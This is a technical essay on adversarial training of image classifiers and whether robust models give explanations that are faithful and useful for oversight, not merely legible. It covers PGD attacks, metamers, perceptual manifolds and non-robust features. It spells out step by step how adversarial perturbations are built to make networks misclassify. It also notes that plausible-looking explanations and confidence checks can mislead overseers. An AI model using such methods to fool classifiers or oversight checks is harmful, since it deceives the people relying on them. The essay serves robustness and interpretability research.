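# Does adversarial robustness make neural networks easier to oversee, or only make them look legible?

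## Adversarial training and three meanings of "interpretable"

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. Researchers developed it as a defence because image classifiers that do well on ordinary photographs fail on photographs that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice. As a side effect, standard methods for explaining a single decision tend to produce pictures in which people can make out a beak or a wheel, whereas for an ordinary network they tend to produce something close to coloured static. Researchers have known this since 2018, and some take it as a sign that adversarially trained networks are easier to understand in general.

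If they are right, this matters for overseeing AI systems, which means predicting what a model will do and finding and fixing its faults. But a picture can look sensible to a person and still misrepresent the computation behind the decision, so how much it matters depends on what "easier to understand" means.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, scores each of several classes, and returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets it wrong. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), points out that this weakness is odd because random noise has to be very strong to change a typical network's answer, yet for virtually any image there is a tiny change that will do it. The boundary between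 two classes is far from the image in most directions and very near in a few, and an attack is a search for those few.

To define "slightly", researchers treat the alteration as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and limit its size with a norm. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation size allowed in the stated norm.

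Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as frog and truck. The usual budget there is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, which means that an attack may change all 3,072 values in an image, but each by no more than 8 on the common brightness scale from 0 to 255. Another common budget is 0.5 in the l2 norm, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every value by the full l-infinity budget has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. A "robust model" is therefore robust to a particular kind of change, and may not resist other kinds.

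### One pass of adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to lower its average loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each input instead. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective in the standard form, for inputs x with labels y from a data distribution D:

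$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation δ, within budget, that hurts most. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose weights that do well even so. For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly in practice, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in short steps of size α:

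$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose one pixel value in a photograph of a frog is 120, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, the settings that Bartoldson and colleagues use. The attack starts from a random perturbation within the budget, say +7, so the network receives 127. The network classifies the perturbed image, and a backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. If the derivative for this value is positive, brightening the pixel would raise the loss, so PGD adds 2 to the perturbation, regardless of the derivative's size. The result, +9, is over budget, so the projection cuts it back to +8, and the next step starts from 128. A neighbouring value with a perturbation of −3 and a negative derivative moves to −5, which is within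 budget, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

All 3,072 values move this way at once. After ten such steps, the trainer computes the loss on the perturbed image, with the label still "frog", and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attack then starts over on the next images, against the new weights. The ten steps make each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

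### How robust the best models are

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. The standard test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their results. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ordinary network listed there correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.0% of attacked ones. An adversarially trained network from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The top entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

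Two results from outside that ranking are higher. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% in 2025 with a different type of network. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gave the leaderboard's top model a new final classifier and measured 76.4%, but used only a quarter of the test images and a different set of attacks. The unmodified model scored 74.1% in the same test. All these figures are upper bounds, since a better attack can only lower them. RobustBench lowered one model's score from 75.28% to 73.10% after stronger attacks. The evidence for 2026 therefore doesn't support a figure more precise than "about three images in four".

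Scale alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, they showed attacked images to people, whose accuracy was also near 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the image enough that the original label no longer fit. So at the commonly used perturbation budget, the norm is an imperfect proxy for what people fail to notice.

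Choosing a robust model for its explanations also means accepting lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. The top robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one point less accurate than the ordinary network on its leaderboard, but it is a larger network and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

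### Input gradients and attributions

PGD uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of a network's output or loss with respect to each part of its input. This gradient is also the simplest explanation of a network's decision. Drawn as an image, it shows the pixels where a small change would affect the result most. An attribution gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. Some attribution methods use the input gradient directly, and others multiply it by the input or average it over many inputs.

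An output's sensitivity to part of the input can be quite different from how much that part contributed. Suppose a model's score is 3a + 0.5b, and the input has a = 0 and b = 4. The gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b, so a looks six times as important. Yet a contributed nothing to this score, and b contributed all of it. Both sets of numbers are exact, but the gradient measures how the score would change with each input, while the products 3a and 0.5b give each input's contribution. Deep networks have the same problem, but no equally clean way to resolve it.

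### Legible, faithful, useful

People who call a model or an explanation "interpretable" may mean any of three things. Legibility is how sensible an explanation or an internal feature looks to a person, whether or not it is accurate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produces the network's output. Usefulness for oversight is how much an explanation helps a person predict a model's behaviour or find and fix its faults. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, writing in 2020 about language systems, used "plausibility" for roughly what legibility means here, and warned against taking it as evidence of faithfulness.

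Suppose a program that is supposed to explain a bird classifier only traces the outlines in each photograph. Its pictures would be very legible, since anyone could pick out the beak and the wing. But they would not be faithful at all, because the program never uses the classifier and would draw the same outlines for a network with random weights. If the classifier were responding to the branches behind the birds, a person who trusted the outlines would never find out. The input gradient of an ordinary network has the opposite problem. It is the exact derivative, so it correctly measures local sensitivity, but most people can't make sense of it.

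Usefulness does not follow automatically from the other two. An overseer may learn nothing from an accurate and readable explanation that the test results had not already shown. People can also sometimes find a fault with very little explanation. In a podcast interview on AI safety, Filan (2023) mentions a program that researchers trained to beat the strongest Go-playing systems. A beginner could beat this program after a day or two of lessons, but a decent human player can watch how it beats a strong system and copy the trick. The player learns about a real weakness in the system this way, but little about its underlying computation.

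The three properties also require different tests. To test legibility, researchers can ask people what they see. To test faithfulness, they have to remove or change the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes as expected. To test usefulness, they can plant a fault in a model and compare how often people find it with and without the explanation. Faithfulness and usefulness still need to be tested even when the legibility result is good.

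### The optimistic argument and its rival

The case that adversarial robustness helps oversight has four steps.

1. Robust models give more legible explanations than standard models do.
2. These explanations are faithful.
3. The internal structure of robust models is simpler too, so that people can more easily take it apart.
4. An overseer can therefore catch more of a robust model's faults.

The first step supports the fourth only together with either the second, which would let the overseer trust explanations drawn on the input, or the third, which would let the overseer study the network's inner workings directly. Even with both, the fourth step holds only if the faults worth catching show up in an explanation and adversarial training does not add new faults.

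Few people have stated all four steps together. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues carefully argued in 2020 that the internal representations of robust models are "seemingly closer to our human intuitions", and that this would ease some worries about trust if later work confirmed it. In the research proposal *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, Bereska (2024) comes nearer to the third step, suggesting that robustness leads to simpler internal representations. One proposed experiment would test whether vulnerable networks show more superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. Bereska also warns of "interpretability illusions" that could give a false sense of security.

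Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the fullest case for this view in 2023, in a series of blog posts called the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* and in the interview with Filan. Casper argues that the study of interpretability and the study of adversarial attacks are "inextricably connected", and gives four links between them. First, more robust networks are more interpretable, and vice versa. Second, interpretability tools can help people design attacks, which is a good test of the tools. Third, attacks are often interpretability tools themselves. Fourth, he thinks that studying a network's internal mechanisms and applying adversarial training to its internal activations are the best-equipped methods for dealing with a model that behaves badly only on rare inputs.

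Casper's reasons go back to a 2019 experiment in which researchers perturbed images so that a network mistook them for another class, then relabelled them as that class. To a person, nearly every new label was wrong. Yet networks trained on these images did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class but that people cannot read. Casper calls such patterns "kind of the enemy of interpretability". On this account, a network that stops relying on them loses the part of its computation that people were least able to follow.

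Casper wants interpretability to help people diagnose and debug networks, which is usefulness for oversight in the sense above. But his first link doesn't separate the three meanings of "interpretable", and most of the support for it concerns how explanations look. He also acknowledged in 2023 that the field was not yet reliably producing tools for finding and fixing faults, and that people might never understand everything useful that a network learns.

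The rival view accepts only the first step. Researchers chose the perturbation budget to cover changes that people cannot see. Training then penalises a network for responding to those changes, so the patterns left in its gradients are, more or less by selection, ones that people can see. On this view, adversarial training fits explanations to human expectations. It shows that one family of invisible patterns has lost influence, but not which visible patterns decide the answer or how the layers combine them. For example, a robust network could classify birds by the branches they sit on and still have a gradient that looks clear to people.

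In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that a robust network can remain quite unlike a human observer. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are weak evidence of a difference from people, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each choice and the average therefore has to be close to half. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The experiment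 tested categories rather than explanations, so it bears on the second step only indirectly.

If the optimists are right, explanations of robust models should do better when researchers change the input, and people should be able to use them to find more planted faults. If the rival view is right, researchers should be able to give a network human-looking gradients without much changing how it reaches its answers.

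## How closely robust models match human perception

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that robust models give more legible explanations than standard ones. The first evidence for this was a set of pictures that MIT researchers published in 2018 and 2019. The contrast is easy to see, but nobody had yet measured it by asking a panel of people what they saw. Later studies did, and found that robust models come closer to human perception than standard models but are still far from it.

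### Where the gradient leads

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for standard and robust networks. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with classes grouped into broad kinds such as dog, bird and fish. For the colour images, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest for display. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks were largest along edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, meaning that they look to people like features of the class.

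A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one image, so Tsipras and colleagues followed it further. They started from a test photograph and ran PGD to raise the loss, as an attacker would, but with a far larger l2 budget than in training. The budget rose from 1 to 40 on the reduced ImageNet and from 0.314 to 4.7 on CIFAR-10. With a standard network, the result looked like the original photograph with noise on top, whereas with a robust network, features of another class appeared and the result could often pass for a member of that class.

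A change of 40 is large enough to turn a real dog into a real bird, so a network that ignored it would misclassify some images. Although this is forty times the training budget, the robust networks' gradients still led to recognisable features at that distance. Adversarial training therefore affects a network well beyond the small region that the attacks explore.

The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomised smoothing, a different way of making a classifier robust. Smoothing replaces a network f with its average output over many noisy copies of the input:

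$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

Here every pixel value receives its own random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ. The averaging yields a guarantee that adversarial training can't offer. If the smoothed scores of the top two classes are p₁ and p₂, the answer stays the same for every change with an l2 length of up to

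$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.5 and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, that length is about 0.64.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, that had been trained on noisy ImageNet photographs but never on adversarial examples. They then searched for images with a high score for a chosen class, taking 300 steps within an l2 budget of 40 and averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The resulting images resembled the chosen class. When the noise level σ was large, the search tended to produce one coherent object, while a small σ scattered pieces of the object across the picture.

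### Generating images and inverting representations

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same procedure to generate images. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training photographs and drew a random starting image from it. This image is blurry but has the typical colours and rough layout of the class. They then ran 60 steps of PGD towards the class, using a budget of 40 on ImageNet, compared with 3 during training. The same classifier could also fill in missing patches, sharpen small images and turn rough sketches into animals. It correctly classified only 45% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a classifier can produce convincing pictures without being especially accurate.

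One failure is more informative than the successes. The group trained a classifier only on horses and zebras, with an l-infinity budget, and tried to use it to turn zebras into horses. The resulting images were implausible, apparently because the network had come to associate "horse" with blue sky, a spurious feature that merely accompanies horses in the data. These images revealed that the network relied on this feature even though it was robust.

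All these images come from class scores. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, went one layer further in. They studied the activations of the penultimate layer, which they call the representation R(x). The network's final answer depends on the input only through these numbers. Given two images x₁ and x₂, they searched for a change to x₁ that would give it the representation of x₂:

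$$\min_{\delta}\; \| R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \|_2$$

Say x₁ is a photograph of a dog and x₂ one of a crab. With a standard network, the search ended with an image that still looked like the dog but had almost exactly the crab's representation, whereas with a robust network the image came to look like the crab. Robust networks also produced images that looked like the target when the search began from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

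Engstrom and colleagues altered images to increase single coordinates of a network's representation. In robust networks, increasing a given coordinate produced the same concept, such as stripes or red limbs, whatever the starting image. The test photographs that activated the coordinate most also showed that concept. In standard networks, the same procedure produced patterns that people could not interpret.

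### What the early studies measured

None of these four studies included an experiment on human observers. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient pictures "only exploratory". Kaur and colleagues judged theirs by eye and admitted that the generated images "often lack global coherence". Their solar dish, for example, was made up of several overlapping dishes. They also chose to maximise the raw class score rather than minimise the usual training loss, partly because this gave more convincing pictures.

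Engstrom and colleagues measured how closely the search could match the target's representation when the size of the change to the image was limited. For a standard network, a small change was enough. For a robust network, the match stayed poor until the change was much larger than the limit used in training. This makes it unlikely that two images that look almost identical have very different representations in a robust network. But because the measurement is only a distance between representations, it doesn't establish that the matching image looks right to a person.

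The Inception Score uses a separate classifier to rate generated images, rewarding those that it labels confidently and that cover many classes. On ImageNet, images from Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real photographs. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 7.4 against the robust classifier's 36.0 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues offered a plausible explanation. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so they inflate any score that depends on another network's confidence. The Fréchet Inception Distance is probably the better guide here.

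*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) also compared two computed quantities, the models' gradients and an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more typical of the data. It found that their similarity rises with robustness up to a moderate level, then falls.

### Metamers

In research on human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at some stage of a network. If the network has the same invariances as people, meaning that the same changes make no difference to its response, a metamer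 of a dog photograph should still look like a dog to people, however much the pixels have changed.

The procedure closely resembles Engstrom's inversion, and Aleksander Mądry worked on both studies. It starts from white noise, so as not to favour any kind of object, and adjusts the noise until the network's activations match those for a photograph. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the match was far better than between random pairs of images and the network put both images in the same class. About 20 people in each experiment then assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

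With standard networks, people recognised metamers from the early stages. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last, where many of the images looked like noise. The pattern held for all ten standard networks tested, including some trained on much larger datasets. It also held for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

For each of the five adversarially trained vision models that the group first tested, people recognised the metamers significantly more often than those of the corresponding standard model. Training on random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit, so the improvement doesn't come just from seeing altered images. This result is the best evidence for the optimists' first premise, because people who had not made the pictures had to identify them.

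Even robust models match human perception only partly. Metamers from their late stages were still not fully recognisable, and the 16-way choice overstates how recognisable they were, because people can often pick the right category from a badly distorted image. Speech-recognition networks gave a similar result when listeners chose among 793 words. Adversarial training generally made those metamers more recognisable too, but it helped more when the researchers perturbed a simulated output of the ear than when they perturbed the sound wave. The match with human perception therefore depends on where training applies the perturbations.

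A more robust model is not necessarily more human-like. Across 26 vision models, robustness and the recognisability of metamers correlated at 0.73, but most of that came from the gap between adversarially trained models and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few models, a moderate relationship could still exist, but a model's score on a robustness leaderboard is evidently a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers are. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image network, were about equally robust, yet people found the metamers of one much easier to recognise. That version filters out fine detail before it shrinks the image, while the other has a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable,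 but that robustness itself is not the cause.

### How the search affects the result

A network and a search together produce every image in these studies, and much of what people recognise can come from the search. The most familiar source is a regulariser, an extra term that steers the search towards natural-looking results. One common kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes images smooth. Researchers had long used regularisers to get presentable images from standard networks. Engstrom and colleagues deliberately left them out, because a regulariser makes it hard to separate what the network contributed from what the researcher put in.

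Feather and colleagues found that adding a smoothness term made the metamers of a standard AlexNet more recognisable, but still less recognisable than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet without the term. So adversarial training adds more than smoothness, and comparing networks means very little if only one network's images are regularised. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) generated images with matching representations under different loss functions and found that the choice of loss can lead to very different conclusions about how well the same networks align with people.

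Two studies from 2025 changed the search in other ways. Feather and colleagues had noticed that when people could recognise a model's metamers, other networks usually could too. This suggests that each network has peculiarities that neither people nor other networks share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) used this by matching one image to several networks, switching between them every few steps. Late-layer metamers matched to a group of networks could look natural, while those matched to a single network remained unrecognisable.

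The other study, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), gives less support to the optimistic view. It searched for invariances without using gradients. For the late layers of standard networks, it found images that are further from the original photograph than metamers are, yet other networks classify these images far more accurately than they classify metamers. The result is only suggestive, because the observers were networks rather than people. But it raises the possibility that part of the contrast in the earlier pictures reflects how well gradients guide a search in each kind of network, rather than what each kind responds to.

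These results don't overturn the failures found by the metamer test. If a network shared human invariances, every image with the same late activations as a dog photograph would look like a dog. One well-matched image of static refutes that, even if a gentler search finds many recognisable dogs. The recognisable images show only that some of the images a network confidently classifies as "dog" look like dogs, not how large a share do.

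### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

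D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Sampling starts from an image of uniform random noise and follows the gradient that raises the probability of the class. It clips any value that leaves the permitted range to the nearest limit, and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9.

They then ask in how many directions the samples vary. Their main measure is the participation ratio. Let λ₁ to λ_D be the variances of the samples along their principal directions, that is, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Then

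$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If a cloud of points in three dimensions spreads equally in every direction, with variances 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. For a long, thin cloud with variances 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5. The measure therefore counts directions but gives little weight to those in which the cloud is thin.

Photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio of about 10, while samples from a standard network have a ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues drew samples from 18 networks of varying robustness and found that the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of the networks was trained to reduce it. The most robust network reached about 250, a twelfth of the standard network's ratio but still about 25 times that of photographs. A second measure, based on the distances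 between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for photographs, at least 500 for the standard network and at least 150 for the most robust. On ImageNet, photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 20, while samples from a standard ResNet-50 have a ratio of more than 130,000.

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so for every image that people would call a cat, there are exponentially many others that the network confidently puts in the same class. The paper calls this "exponential misalignment" and offers it as the reason adversarial examples exist. Its simplified model replaces the manifold with a randomly placed ellipsoid of d dimensions. The directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent then contribute an average of (D − d)/6 to the squared distance between a random image and the ellipsoid. This contribution is about 510 when d = 10 and only 2 when d =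 3,060. A set that extends in nearly every direction is therefore close to every image, including photographs of other things.

For most networks and classes, the samples look like noise. The recognisable samples come from the networks and classes with the lowest participation ratios. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the published samples for horse (140), dog (133) and deer (80) are recognisable. In a network with 60% robust accuracy, dog (307) and horse (289) are recognisable. In a network with 43%, no class is recognisable, and the lowest ratio is 1,397. On ImageNet, the samples from the more robust networks show textures and parts of objects but not whole objects. The authors again judged the samples by eye.

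This doesn't fully agree with the metamer experiments, in which robustness did not reliably predict recognisability among adversarially trained models. The two studies measured different things, and the 18 networks range widely in robustness, starting from zero. A few recognisable horses are also much weaker evidence than answers from a panel of observers. Other statistics suggest that a lower participation ratio doesn't by itself make the samples natural. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary were hardly closer to those of photographs than expected by chance.

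### What starting from noise changes

The samples from the perceptual manifold look much worse than the 2019 pictures, even though many of the networks used to generate the samples are more robust. This is partly because the searches that produced the two sets of images had different starting points, objectives and stopping rules.

| Study | Start | Aim | End of the search | Evidence of likeness |
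|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | Test photograph | Higher loss | Highest loss within a large budget | Authors' inspection |
| Santurkar and colleagues | Blur fitted to the class | Class score | 60 steps | Inspection, scores from other networks |
| Kaur and colleagues | Photograph or fitted blur | Class score | 300 steps | Authors' inspection |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Photograph or noise | Another image's representation | 10,000 steps | Inspection, distance between representations |
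| Feather and colleagues | White noise | A photograph's activations | Close match | People's answers |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Uniform noise | Class probability | Probability of 0.9 | Inspection, participation ratio |

A search that starts from noise has to create the structure of an image, whereas one that starts from a photograph, or from a blur in the right colours, only has to add features to a structure that is already there. If a search from noise stops as soon as the network is confident, it may end before that structure appears. Santurkar and colleagues, and Kaur and colleagues, ran their searches for a fixed number of steps, so features of the class could keep accumulating after the network became confident.

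Where the search starts also affects the participation ratio, most of all for standard networks. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples. A million images of uniform noise, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the standard network's 3,060. This is probably because the standard network becomes confident after such a small change that the samples are still essentially the noise they started from. Consistent with this, the measured distances shrink towards zero for the networks with the highest ratios. If the search had started from photographs, an equally small change would have left them looking like photographs, and the ratio would have been far lower. So 3,060 should not be read as a property of the network alone. It does still show a problem with the network, which is that noise of almost any kind is very close to an image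 it confidently classifies as a cat.

The participation ratio is more informative for the most robust networks. Their samples are at a squared distance of around 600 from the starting noise, more than the average of 512 between two random images. The search has replaced the noise, and the ratio of 250 describes what it put there. As a check, Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs, and the distances closely tracked those from noise but were slightly shorter. They compared only distances, so we don't know how starting from photographs would change the participation ratio.

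Starting from noise can't fully explain the poor samples, because Engstrom and colleagues also started from noise and got recognisable images from a robust network. But they tried to match the full representation of a particular photograph, which gives far more information about what the image should contain than a class label. Their networks were also trained on larger images and with l2 budgets, whereas the 18 CIFAR-10 networks came from an l-infinity leaderboard. No experiment here varies these factors separately, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

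The threshold of 0.9, by contrast, makes the poor samples harder to excuse, because robust networks are usually less confident than that on real images. On CIFAR-10 test photographs that they classify correctly, they typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70%. Yet for most classes, the search found noise-like images that the same networks assign to the class with more than 90% probability. An overseer who relied on low confidence to flag strange inputs would miss these images and flag many ordinary photographs.

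## Why adversarial training makes gradients look human

The adversarial training objective penalises wrong answers on perturbed images and contains no term for how a gradient looks. Researchers have offered several explanations of why the gradients become recognisable anyway, and which explanation is right matters for oversight. The network may have started to classify images by features that people can see, in which case the clearer gradient reflects a real change in the computation. Or the gradient may have taken on the general look of natural images, which would make it clearer without making it more informative about the network's decision.

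### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) starts from the predictive patterns, invisible to people, that Casper called the enemy of interpretability. A standard network learns to use them because ordinary training rewards anything predictive. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with a tiny change to the image, so relying on it raises the loss during adversarial training, and the network stops using it.

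In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the usefulness of a feature is the average of y·f(x), which is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation δ from the allowed set Δ:

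$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.5, and an attack can reduce the first feature's usefulness by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. Their robust usefulness is then 0.4 and −0.3. The second feature helps on ordinary images but points to the wrong class under attack, so it is a useful, non-robust feature.

The main evidence that such features exist is the relabelling experiment that Casper later relied on. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph and used PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to alter the photograph so that a standard network was more likely to assign it to that class. They then gave the photograph the new label. They chose the new class at random in one version and used the next class on the list in another, so that dogs were labelled "frog" and frogs were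 labelled "horse".

They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. The network trained on random labels scored 63.3% and the one trained on shifted labels scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Guessing would score 10%. On the reduced ImageNet, the figures were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

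The shifted labels make the better test, because everything a person can see in those images supports the wrong answer. A network that learned from the visible features would label a test frog as a horse. The new network gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the perturbations, the result reversed, and the new network gave the correct answer 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. So an attack on the robust network could insert, within the perturbation budget, little that predicts the new class, as one would expect if adversarial training had removed the network's reliance on invisible patterns.

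Ilyas and colleagues also used a robust network as a filter. For each photograph, they started from a different photograph chosen at random and searched for an image with the same representation in the robust network as the original. Anything the robust network doesn't use would then come mostly from the unrelated starting photograph and would not help to predict the label. Ordinary training on the filtered images gave 85.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 48.2% under attacks with an l2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 4.5% under the same attacks.

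### Objections to the feature account

Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, which can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy after relabelling with random labels. This explanation applies less to the version with shifted labels, because there the much stronger visible features of the original photograph count against the correct answer.

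Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that do not fool other networks and contain no features a new network could learn from. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as one.

A more basic objection is that the invisible patterns may not be features at all. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built robust and non-robust training sets by the filtering method, then trained networks on each set with labels and with three methods that use no labels. They measured how well a linear classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result for the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the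 non-robust set reached 0.645 of the original result when training used labels. It reached 0.074 with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image, and 0.141 with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. The robust set reached 0.880 with labels, 0.775 with contrastive learning and 0.861 with the diffusion model.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training. They also found that the robustness gained from the filtered images was limited under AutoAttack and mostly absent with the other training methods, which weakens the filtering experiment as evidence. But the problem for explanations remains, because a faithful explanation of a standard classifier has to include any shortcut it uses, even one that wouldn't help any other kind of network.

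This is why Ilyas and colleagues think standard networks cannot have explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". If a network relies on patterns that people cannot see, a method that produces a clean picture of it has left those patterns out. On their account, the network has to change first, and legible gradients are a by-product of that change.

### Two features and one gradient

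Ilyas and colleagues also proved a result linking dropped features to the gradient's direction. They consider two Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The best classifier is linear, and its gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Each coordinate therefore gets more weight when the classes are further apart on it, and much more when points within each class vary little on it.

Let μ be (1, 0.2), with a variance of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.01 on the second. The gradient then points along (1, 20). The second coordinate dominates because it separates the classes more reliably, even though the gap between them is smaller there. It is a useful, non-robust feature, since a change of 0.2 moves a typical point of one class halfway to the other on that coordinate. The line between the class centres runs along (1, 0.2), about 76 degrees from the gradient. Someone who expected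 the gradient to show the obvious difference between the classes would find it baffling.

With a small l2 budget, robust training learns the same centres but larger variances. It replaces each true variance s with

$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where λ tends to fall as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances become about 1.19 and 0.14. The large one has hardly changed, while the small one is nearly 14 times its true value. The gradient now points along (0.84, 1.46), about 49 degrees from the line between the centres. The general theorem is a statement about the worst case over all positions of the centres, so it does not promise an improvement for every pair of classes.

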